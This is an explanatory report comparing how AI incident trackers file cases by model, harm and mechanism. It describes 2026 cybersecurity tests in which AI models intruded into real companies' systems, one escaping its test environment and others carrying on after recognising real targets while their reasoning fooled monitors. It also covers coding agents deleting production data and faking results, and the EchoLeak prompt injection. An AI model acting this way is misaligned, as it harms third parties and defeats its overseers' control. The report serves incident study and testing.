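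Systems made of several models are even harder to file by model. In EvalEval's *Review summary* of the Every Eval Ever format, a reviewer asked how to submit results for a system that passes work between models. The reply was that support for such systems would come later, when the format became more modular. For now, a contributor has to choose one model or invent a name for the whole system.

Sometimes nobody outside the affected organisation knows which model was involved. The AI Incident Database's *Enterprise IT systems* page includes a case from September 2026 in which an unnamed organisation told Spain's data protection authority that an attacker had used an AI agent to alter personal data. The agent ran on a known language model, but the authority has not identified it, so a search by model will not find the case. Software security uses product identifiers to match flaws to products,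 but these only help once somebody knows what the product is.

When the model is known, the incidents filed under it may differ widely. One model page in the AI Incident Database lists a dispute over whether Gemini referred a man to crisis resources, an audit of chatbots that repeated Russian disinformation, and a safety test in which agents probed a research organisation's website. This grouping is useful for a regulator who wants one company's whole record, but someone designing a test for any one of these failures would have to discard most of the results.

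### What developers write down in advance

Developers also record the failures they expect in model cards, which are documents published alongside models that describe their intended uses and limitations. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* draws on 461,181 model cards collected in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Of these, 64,116, or 14 per cent, had a section on risks. About 85 per cent of those sections contained nothing substantial, mostly because developers had left in the template's placeholder text. Removing copies left 2,672 cards with risk content of their own, under 1 per cent of the total. Someone who looks up a model to learn how it might fail will therefore usually find no risk section, or one with only placeholder or copied text.

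The researchers then used a language model to sort the risks in the cards and the incidents in the AI Incident Database into the same categories. It sorted each risk three times, and the researchers kept a category only if it came up at least twice. In a sample of 50 risks, the results matched human labels 84 per cent of the time.

| Category | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
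|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers can find biased or incorrect output by running the model. Fraud is harder to foresee from the model alone because it requires someone who wants to cheat, and the researchers suggest that this is why developers rarely mention malicious use. A tester who drew scenarios only from model cards would write too few tests for malicious use.

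The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The researchers counted every mention of a risk, so a warning that many developers had copied into their own cards counted many times. The incidents come largely from news reports, which cover some kinds of incident more than others. But the difference between 4 and 22 per cent is large and has an obvious explanation.

The study also shows how a missing category can inflate another. The researchers sorted the catalogue again with a Google DeepMind taxonomy that had no category for technical failures of the model. They put the risks that didn't clearly fit anywhere under representation and toxicity, which then accounted for more than 62 per cent of the catalogue. Under the other taxonomy, discrimination and toxicity had accounted for 44 per cent. Someone who saw only the higher figure would overestimate how much developers worried about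 these risks.

### The security tests of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI did so on 21 July. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, each involving a different organisation. Meta confirmed a case on 5 August, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes its spokesperson comparing the case to the earlier ones. In September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. According to Willison, Google had known since July and disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it. Google's explanation was that Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real.

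The AI Incident Database has separate records for the four developers:

| Developer | Incident numbers | What the records cover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1604 | the intrusion at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | 1627, 1628, 1629 and 1685 | one model in each record |
| Meta | 1649 | one outside company |
| Google | 1700 | three outside companies |

Anthropic's three July incidents together involved three organisations, as did Google's single incident. A count by developer would show three times as many incidents for Anthropic because the editors divided the events differently. The count also depends on how hard each company looked and how much it chose to publish. In August, Anthropic found the case that became incident 1685, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed.

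Some headings in the database do group cases from different companies. Anthropic and Meta had both used the outside testing company Irregular, and the AI Incident Database's *Irregular* page lists Anthropic's July cases, Meta's and Google's. A searcher would have to know the tester's name to find that page. The more obvious place to look is the database's *AI evaluation organizations* page, which includes the Anthropic and Google cases but omits Meta's, because the editors tagged Meta's case, *Incident 1649*, with Irregular and not with the broader heading.

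The victim headings divide the cases in yet another way. The AI Incident Database files Meta's and Google's records under "Targets of autonomous AI-enabled intrusion operations", along with an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-linked group. For at least two of Anthropic's own test incidents, the editors filed the victims under "Companies" instead. A researcher using the more specific heading would therefore find testing accidents mixed with deliberate spying, and would miss some of the accidents.

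Editors can also link records by hand. They linked Meta's case to one of Anthropic's, which helps a searcher get from one developer's records to another's. On the AI Incident Database's page for *Incident 1604*, however, the editors suggest another OpenAI case as a similar incident, in which agents posted users' images to outside websites.

The OECD monitor grouped the events differently. It put Anthropic's three July cases into one record, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), and covered the same three again in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). It created two records for Meta's single case on the same day. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions modifications to the outside systems, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing*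 (2026) states that there was no damage. OpenAI's case has its own record, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

Another OECD record, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), groups cases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This grouping is closer to what someone interested in mechanisms would want, but the record's AI-generated summary attributes all three companies' cases to a test environment that Irregular managed. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) instead reports that configuration errors had left the internet open to Anthropic's and Meta's models, whereas OpenAI's agent had found its own way out of the test environment. Anyone who took a mechanism label from the OECD summary would therefore misclassify OpenAI's case.

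Whether all these cases belong together depends on what one wants to prevent. An engineer who builds test environments would separate OpenAI's case from Anthropic's and Meta's, because closing an open connection would not have stopped an agent that could break out. A tester might care more about whether a model stops once it realises its target is real. Gemini stopped in all three of Google's cases, and an internal Anthropic research model also stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised it was attacking a real company but carried on because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Filing by developer would group the research model with Opus 4.7, although the research model was more like Gemini in this respect.

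The label "stopped" is less reliable than it looks, though. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes restarting the research model from different points in its transcript. In most of these reruns the model continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

The same assessment changed Anthropic's explanation of its July cases. The company had first called them closer to operational failures, since Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation and seemed to believe it. After studying the transcripts more closely, rerunning parts of them with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. A curator who had filed the cases by mechanism in July would have had to move them in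 September, but their place in an index by developer and model would not have changed. This is an advantage of indexing by model, although Anthropic could make the correction only because it had kept the transcripts.

An automated labeller that relies on a model's account of itself could file a reckless action as an honest mistake. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitors would have missed the case of Claude Mythos 5, which had kept insisting that it was in a simulation, because its reasoning convinced them too.

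If records were filed by exact version, a tester would find little relevant to Anthropic's newer models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The earlier incident was therefore a useful warning about both newer models, but Mythos 5's rate did not predict theirs. Anthropic is cautious about the figures because the newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

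A developer's own logs can at least show how many runs had no incident. Anthropic's three July incidents involved six runs, because Opus 4.7 had attacked the same target in four of them. Six out of 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Seven out of 481 million is about one in 69 million. The second rate is far lower mainly because the larger pool included many transcripts unrelated to cybersecurity. The first is more useful to a tester because it covers only cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, although the search behind it missed some of those tests.

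## Filing by harm: the main incident trackers

People outside an AI company rarely see its logs or transcripts, so the main incident trackers work from public accounts. Many of their categories describe the type of harm, how severe it was and who suffered it. The main sets of categories come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, MIT, the OECD and AIAAIC. These sets overlap a good deal, but coders using different sets may file the same event beside quite different records.

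### CSET's AI Harm Framework

CSET created the first complete taxonomy for the AI Incident Database, as McGregor reported in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (2021). CSET's staff later drew on a year of annotating about 100 incidents to write a more general scheme, which Hoffmann and Frase (2023) describe in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*.

A coder first checks that four elements are present: an entity that suffered, a harm that happened or reasonably could have, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. This was not an AI harm, because the train's AI functions played no part in the crash.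 Deepfake pornography counts as an AI harm even though the software works as intended and the user is at fault.

The coder then decides whether the harm is tangible or intangible. A third party can observe and verify tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss, or damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The suggested intangible categories are harmful content, discrimination, loss of privacy, and violations of rights or democratic norms. One incident can involve both kinds. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the tangible harm was the debt families fell into, and the intangible harm was the system's singling out of immigrant families.

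CSET separates tangible from intangible harm because its annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a disappointment for viewers, while others might argue that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

The coder also records whether the harm happened. Suppose a self-driving car fails to detect a red light because of the angle of the sun. If the car hits a pedestrian, CSET calls this a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is a harm issue. In the version of the framework written for the AI Incident Database, coders make this distinction only for tangible harm, because news reports seldom contain enough detail to make it for intangible harm.

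That version also has a fairly narrow definition of AI, which excludes rule-based and statistical formulas. Hoffmann and Frase cite a decades-old equation for estimating kidney function, which contained a multiplier for race and underestimated the risk to African American patients. Although it caused harm, the equation does not count as AI under this definition, so someone looking for precedents of biased medical software would not find it among CSET's AI harms.

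### MIT's domains and severity scale

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, its tracker classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model does the labelling. One set of labels comes from the domain taxonomy in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, which has seven domains:

1. Discrimination and toxicity
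2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors
5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental risks
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The domains now divide into 24 subdomains, although the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* still gives 23. The current taxonomy lists fraud as 4.2 and cyberattacks as 4.3, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident trends page labels fraud 4.3. An analyst who matched the two by number would count fraud incidents as cyberattacks.

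Some domains name harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, while others name sources of harm, such as malicious actors and system failures. A criminal's use of a deepfake to steal money therefore belongs in domain 4, while an equal loss caused by a malfunctioning trading program belongs in domain 7. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the model must assign each incident to one domain and one subdomain, even when several apply.

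Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, notes that the domains sort risks and have no specific categories for deaths, financial losses or property damage, which policymakers would probably want to see. Mylius therefore added a severity scale with ten harm categories based on CSET's. The language model first summarises an incident, lists the harms and assigns the domain. In a second step, it rates each harm using the list of harms but not the commentary in the original reports, because that commentary had led to errors.

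The scale has since grown to 13 categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. The additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's grasp of what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each category has five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

MIT FutureTech, a research group, published thresholds for the ten original categories when it surveyed experts about AI risks. One to 99 deaths count as substantial, as does a direct financial loss of $1 million to $100 million. A severe loss is at most $10 billion and a catastrophic one is at least $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

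Mylius does not treat a given level as equally bad in every category, but the tracker lets users sort incidents by their highest rating in any category. Under the survey's thresholds, this would rank an incident that cost a company $2 million level with one that killed 50 people.

### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

The OECD monitor also relies on language models, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Models first classify a news event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. They then classify the individual articles about it, and the most common result overrides the first classification. Finally, a model uses three articles from different outlets to fill in the harm type, severity and affected stakeholders.

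In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) list the options for harm type, severity and stakeholders in a form they hope many countries will adopt. The harm types are physical, psychological, reputational, economic or property, environmental, public interest or critical infrastructure, human or fundamental rights, and other. Severity runs from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster. Stakeholders include consumers, children, workers, businesses, governments and the general public.

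The form has 29 fields, of which seven are mandatory. The mandatory fields include harm type, severity and how the AI was related to the incident, with options such as direct cause, human error, and overreliance or misuse. The name of the AI system and any fault in the underlying model are optional. A complete report can therefore record that an AI system directly caused a financial loss without identifying the system or what went wrong inside it.

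*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) proposed nine harm types for AIAAIC, divided into 69 specific harms. The types are autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. A coder lists every harm in the incident and marks each as actual if the sources explicitly state that it happened, or potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. The volunteers who developed the taxonomy made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents and compared their answers to find unclear definitions.

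### One death under each taxonomy

In March 2018 an Uber car in autonomous mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Hoffmann and Frase count the case as an AI harm because the car's model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised her late. The AI Incident Database records it as *Incident 4* and, under the MIT taxonomy, files it as a lack of capability or robustness (subdomain 7.3). The remaining labels in the table follow from the published definitions and thresholds.

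| Taxonomy | Labels for the death | What else the same labels would bring up |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | tangible harm to physical health, event | any injury linked to AI, down to scraped skin |
| MIT domains | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | unreliable AI of every kind, whether or not anyone was hurt |
| MIT severity scale | physical harm, substantial | incidents with between one and 99 deaths |
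| OECD | physical harm, serious incident, general public | other deaths and serious injuries among the public |
| AIAAIC | physical harm, actual | injuries, and also damage to physical property |

AIAAIC's physical category covers property damage as well as bodily harm. If a self-driving car hit an empty parked car, AIAAIC's coders would file the damage under the same harm type as Herzberg's death, while CSET's and the OECD's would file it under property. A road safety researcher who added up "physical" harms across the trackers would be counting some property damage along with the casualties.

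Of these labels, only subdomain 7.3 reflects how the car failed, and it is so general that it would probably also fit the Scottish football camera.

### Why harm became the usual heading

Journalists can often report a harm on the day it happens, but the cause takes longer to find, and the developer often has the evidence. Hoffmann and Frase observe that developers rarely publish how they built their systems, so news reports often lack technical detail. The OECD's procedure makes causes even harder to include, because the model writes the labels when the record enters the monitor, which collects articles for only four days after the event. A technical investigation published a month later will normally not change the labels, and the software may treat the investigation as a separate event.

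Legal duties often depend on harm too. The reporting rules in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly apply only after harm has occurred, so regulators enforcing them need to sort cases by what happened to people and property.

Abercrombie and colleagues also wanted categories that the public could understand and that would apply to any technology. A mechanism label such as "injected instructions" suits a language model but makes little sense for facial recognition. But a wrongful arrest violates someone's rights whatever software led to it. Harm labels can therefore cover both old and new kinds of AI, as a tracker spanning many years must.

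Turri and Dzombak (2022) warn in *Why We Need to Know More* that taxonomies built too heavily on an incident's observable features, rather than the underlying factors that produced it, oversimplify the data and make causes hard to identify. They still think that recording observable features carefully can help analysts find causes, and give as an example the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, mechanics and others. They argue that AI trackers also need details such as a system's inputs and outputs, its training data and any retraining.

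### What harm labels have answered

Harm labels make it easy to see who was harmed. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, race is the most common basis for unequal treatment, with 43 of the coded incidents, followed by sex with 21 and national origin or immigration status with 12. Disability, religion, and sexual orientation or gender identity have 11 each. A tester deciding which groups to include in a fairness test could start with these counts, though they also depend on which cases reporters noticed.

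CSET's annotators also recorded the sector. The charts give the counts twice, once for all coded incidents and once for those that meet CSET's definition of an AI harm:

| Sector | All coded incidents | Incidents that meet CSET's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 |
| Transport and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 20 | 13 |
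| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Education | 15 | 6 |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 |

Information and communication ranks first under either definition, but the choice of definition greatly affects the counts for some lower-ranked sectors. The narrower definition removes more than half of the health and education cases but only two of the 16 in law enforcement. Comparisons between sectors therefore depend on which count is used. Neither count gives a rate, because the charts do not show how much each sector uses AI.

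MIT's labels are more useful for trends. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of all reported incidents. The Initiative notes that the *2026 World Disasters Report* and *Time* magazine have used the tracker to report on trends.

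Capability failures have fallen as a share of reported incidents, but their number may still have grown. Booth (2026), a reporter at *Time*, wrote that reports of AI incidents grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. If the total rises from 100 incidents to 150 while a category's share drops from 40 to 30 per cent, its count still grows from 40 to 45. Teams that build fraud defences have good reason to notice that fraud makes up a growing share of reports, but the falling share of capability failures doesn't mean that the problem is going away for teams that test reliability.

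Both sets of figures tend to miss diffuse harms, since the trackers record individual incidents. In an earlier version of its tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found only one incident with more than negligible direct damage to the environment. That is weak evidence that AI does little such damage. Abercrombie and colleagues point to the energy and water that data centres take from local communities. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its scale does not capture diffuse harms such as the displacement of workers.

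### Unlike failures together, like failures apart

CSET's category of financial loss covers both stock market crashes involving trading algorithms and a 2019 deepfake scam that cost a British firm several hundred thousand dollars. An engineer would prevent the crashes by limiting what the algorithms can do, whereas the firm needed a better way to verify who was asking for money. A test designer who retrieved both under "financial loss" would therefore learn little from one about preventing the other.

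Harm labels sometimes bring similar failures together. The OECD monitor applies its label for economic or property harm to four cases of AI systems deleting data: *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) and *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). All four also share the industry label "IT infrastructure and hosting", so a searcher who combined the two labels would find them together.

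Even so, the causes seem to differ. The monitor's explanation of the website case emphasizes the lack of manual review and backup checks, while the monitor attributes the GPT-5.6 case to how the model interpreted its users' instructions and permissions. Better backups would have limited the damage in both cases, but they would not help a model recognize what it has permission to delete.

As in the twelve-record example, the same search would also miss agents that overstepped their permissions but exposed private data instead. Among the four deletions, the Replit and PocketOS records also carry the label "reputational", but the GPT-5.6 record does not, so a search for reputational harm would miss it.

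Links that don't depend on the harm can partly fix this. The AI Incident Database's record of the Replit case includes an editor's note pointing to a similar case, in which Google's Gemini CLI reportedly deleted a user's files. The database's index of systems also lists the Replit and GPT-5.6 cases together under "LLM-integrated code assistants".

Failures that do no damage fit awkwardly into a harm index. If an agent started deleting a hospital's records and an engineer happened to disconnect it in time, CSET's coders could mark this as a near miss. The OECD also has categories for hazards and serious hazards. On MIT's scale, however, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm, so this one would get the lowest rating in every category. Someone who looked only at those ratings could not tell it from a trivial mistake.

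Filing by severity can also separate a minor failure from a serious one with a similar cause. The football camera mistook a man's head for a ball, and the Uber car failed to recognise a woman as a pedestrian. Both systems misclassified a person, but the woman died, whereas the camera's error might not count as harm at all. MIT's tracker lets users hide incidents below a chosen severity, and doing so would probably hide the camera incident.

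A car engineer might not learn much from a football camera, but the problem is more serious when the systems are alike. In CSET's red-light example, an engineer who searched only for injuries would miss the same car making the same mistake at an empty junction.

### Policy and compensation

Grouping different failures by the harm they caused is useful for some purposes. A government deciding whether to fund help for fraud victims needs to know how many people lost money and how much, more than whether the criminals cloned a voice or faked a video. A no-fault compensation fund would pay for an injury without establishing why the machine failed. If officials had only mechanism labels, they would have to search every category for injuries, and they would miss any that the records left out.

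Hoffmann and Frase add that tracking harms that actually occurred can show whether existing safeguards work. A city that imposes new rules on self-driving cars wants fewer injuries overall. If injuries from perception errors fell but injuries from braking errors rose by as much, an index by mechanism would show one success and one failure, even though the total number of injuries had not changed.

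The argument is weaker for compensation that depends on fault, because a court needs to know the cause to decide whether the developer, the operator or the user was responsible. CSET's test of a direct link establishes that the AI contributed to the harm, but it doesn't assign blame.

Policymakers also need to know the amount of harm, which a harm label alone does not show. Perset and colleagues include a field for deaths, injuries, economic losses, the number of people affected and any compensation, but reporters may leave it blank. An official who wants the total cost of a type of harm may still have to read the original articles.

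## Filing by mechanism: taxonomies of causes

An index by mechanism groups failures by how they happened, regardless of the harm they caused. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started an early public list of this kind in 2018. It covers specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its objective in a way its designers did not intend. In one entry, a boat in a racing game circles endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. In another, from 1994, simulated creatures bred for speed evolve to be very tall and fall over. An index by model would separate these entries because the systems share little technology, and a harm tracker would omit both because neither system hurt anyone. Listed together, they suggest testing any new system with a measurable objective for specification gaming.

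Krakovna's list covers only one mechanism, so it needs no categories, but a database of all kinds of incidents does. Its curators must decide how far back to look for a cause. For the Replit deletion, they could stop at the command the agent ran, or go back to the permissions it had or to how its developer trained the model.

### Goals, methods and failures

*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, starts from what the public usually knows about an incident. Coders using its taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures, label each incident with the system's goal, such as translation; the methods its engineers used, such as a transformer neural network; and the technical causes of the harm, such as too little training data. Outsiders nearly always know the goal, can often find out the methods, and usually have to infer the causes.

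The worked example is an incident in which Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The coding takes six steps:

1. The coder reads the reports and labels the goal as translation.
2. The coder retrieves earlier incidents with the same goal, including one about gender bias in Google Translate, and notes which methods those systems used.
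3. The coder gathers what specialists know about translation systems and their weak points.
4. From all this, the coder infers the likely methods, here a neural network that learns from how words occur together.
5. The coder searches again, this time for incidents that share those methods.
6. The coder picks the likely causes, here limited training data and distributional bias, meaning a skew in the data from which the system learned.

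The coder marks each label "known" if it is nearly certain and "potential" if it is only likely, links it to a passage in the reports and writes down the reasoning. In the first 41 incidents, 48.68 per cent of labels were known and 51.32 per cent were potential. These figures include goals, so they probably overstate how well established the causes were. The average incident had 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 causes, or about 304 labels in all, 49 of them goals. If coders marked every goal as known, about 61 per cent of the method and cause labels were only potential.

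A tester looking for ideas can include the potential labels, since a wrong guess wastes only some reading time. Someone counting the failures caused by limited training data would do better to leave them out, even though this lowers recall.

The second and fifth steps are risky because coders consult the labels on earlier incidents. If coders guess wrong about the cause of the first few translation failures, later coders may mistake the guess for an established pattern and repeat it. The written reasoning lets a reviewer trace such an error, but only if the reviewer goes back and reads it.

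Expert coders needed about three to five minutes per incident when suitable labels existed, and 20 to 30 when they had to create new ones. Paeth and colleagues report that by 2024 coders had applied the taxonomy to 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents, and that it fits some incidents badly. For example, someone who makes a deepfake to deceive voters may cause harm with software that works correctly, which leaves the coder no technical failure to label.

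### Who acted, and with what intent

MIT's causal taxonomy requires much less technical knowledge. It originally classified risks, and the AI Incident Tracker now also applies it to incidents. A coder records whether a human, an AI or something else caused the harm, whether that entity intended the outcome, and whether the harm arose before or after deployment. Sidhu and colleagues trace the scheme to a 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI.

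These labels separate deepfake fraud, which a human commits on purpose, from accidents, but they are much less useful for telling accidents apart. The Replit deletion, the death of Elaine Herzberg and the football camera that followed a referee's head would probably all be labeled AI, unintentional and after deployment.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) calls the categories too broad because they do not distinguish a developer from an organisation that adopts its product, or data preparation from model development. Its own taxonomy, based on 202 privacy and ethics incidents from AIAAIC, has 13 incident types across four stages of a system's life. It also records causes, responsible entities, impacts and who disclosed the incident.

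Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, offers a scheme of intermediate detail. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated:

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | a developer builds the system to do harm | apps that turn photographs into fake nudes |
| Misuse | a user turns an ordinary system to harmful ends | forum users imitating celebrities' voices to spread hate |
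| Attack | someone exploits a security weakness | prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | the system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | an Arkansas program that miscalculated disabled people's care hours |
| Failure of human oversight | the people in charge don't catch or overrule a bad output | staff who invalidated English tests after faulty software had flagged 97 per cent of them |
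| Integration harm | a working system does damage in its particular setting | scheduling software that gave Starbucks staff unpredictable hours |

Two healthcare cases show how filing by mechanism regroups records. The Arkansas program mishandled conditions such as cerebral palsy, and people lost hours of home care. NarxCare, a tool that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, left some patients without painkillers because doctors feared losing their licences if they overrode the score. Filed by harm, both cases might fall under loss of care. Correcting the software would fix the Arkansas problem but would not remove the legal pressure on doctors. Hoffmann instead files NarxCare with the English tests, which led the British government to cancel thousands of visas. In both of those cases, people deferred to software they were supposed to check, so someone designing a review procedure could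 learn from both.

Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database by the six mechanisms, allowing more than one per incident. AI failure was the most common, with 89 incidents. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders rarely know which model a system uses or what its developer intended. The distinction matters to a regulator, who would act against the developer for harm by design and against the user for misuse. Hoffmann reports the 48 separately from the confirmed cases, so searchers can see how many incidents they would miss by using only the confirmed labels.

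### Adding the context

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow their approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators look behind a pilot's mistake to the working conditions and management decisions that made it more likely. They sort the causes of agent failures into three groups:

- **System factors** are fixed features of the agent, such as its training data, its learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and its scaffolding.
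- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion. They include an unclear task, a tool with too many permissions and a web page with hidden commands.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use the term for convenience and do not assume that agents think as people do.

They illustrate the need for context with two collisions, an example from Paeth and colleagues. The same type of vehicle causes similar injuries in both, but one vehicle brakes unexpectedly and the other misidentifies a stop sign. A coder with little information could file both as collisions due to distribution shift, meaning the vehicle met conditions unlike those in its training data. The records would then look like two cases of one failure. If the coder also recorded the trigger and the type of error, evaluators could see that the failures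 need different tests, one of when the vehicle decides to brake and one of how it reads signs.

Public reports often lack the information needed to classify a failure by its cause. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's confidential data, a flaw known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues can identify a system factor, since Copilot's filters didn't stop the email or the leak, and a contextual factor, the email itself. They can't identify the cognitive error. Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway.

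Settling this would require the agent's activity logs and written reasoning, although such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep full logs for a set period, along with records of system changes and of the tools the agent used, and to show them to investigators on request.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues took a more limited approach, recording only the features of a mechanism that a public source might establish. Their Agent Incident Registry covers events disclosed from 2022 until 5 September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. A curator reviewed every possible duplicate and merged 115 into other records, which left 487. Each record has at least one retrievable source and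 a verbatim quotation that supports it. The team set aside another 52 leads that had no retrievable source.

The curator fills in the same fields for every record and marks a value as unknown where the source is silent:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Causal role | whether the agent acted, the AI was a target, a person acted on its output, or someone merely elicited a response |
| Disclosure route | how the event became public |
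| Outcome | whether anyone suffered a real consequence |
| Autonomy | how independently the system acted in this event, whatever its advertising promised |
| Attack surface | which of twelve kinds of system the event involved, such as a coding agent or a browser agent |
| Vector | what set the failure off, in eight broad families |
| Guardrail | which safeguards the source mentions and whether they held |

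These fields exposed the gap in InjecAgent, the set of attack tests described earlier. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that an agent might use with 62 attacks. Kumar and colleagues matched each tool to the most similar surface in the registry, which put 434 cases under enterprise assistants, 434 under browser agents, 186 under coding agents and none under the other nine surfaces. Every case used the same vector, a planted instruction. Of the registry's 92 failures without an attacker, 87 did real harm. In some of them, agents ran destructive commands or published things without being asked.

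An index by harm could easily have hidden the absence of tests without an attacker. Private data can leak because an attacker planted an instruction or because an agent made a mistake, so a tester comparing InjecAgent with a list of past harms might count data leaks as covered. Kumar and colleagues suggest filling the gap with tests that contain no hostile text but vary the agent's workload and permissions, or make it recover from faults. The figure of three surfaces depends partly on how they matched the tools, because InjecAgent itself runs on a generic agent, but the gap does not depend on that choice.

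The registry also shows how misleading a simple percentage can be. In 336 records a generative AI system acted as an agent, and 81 of these, or 24 per cent, involved real harm. It would be wrong to conclude that about a quarter of agent failures hurt someone. The figure mostly reflects how the cases became public, as the counts for all 487 records show:

| Disclosure route | Records | With real harm |
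|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

People who disclose or demonstrate a flaw usually do so before it harms anyone. As they publish more of this work, the share of records with real harm falls, even if agents in everyday use do just as much damage. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with real harm. Excluding that site raises the share from 24 to 31 per cent, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40 per cent.

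Disclosure also explains much of an apparent effect of autonomy. Among the 336 records, the share with real harm climbs from 8 per cent for simple assistants to 54 per cent for fully autonomous systems. The picture changes once the records are split by route, with attacks in the wild and safety failures in one column and disclosed flaws and demonstrations in the other:

| Autonomy | All records with real harm | Attacks in the wild and safety failures | Disclosed flaws and demonstrations |
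|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval to act | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

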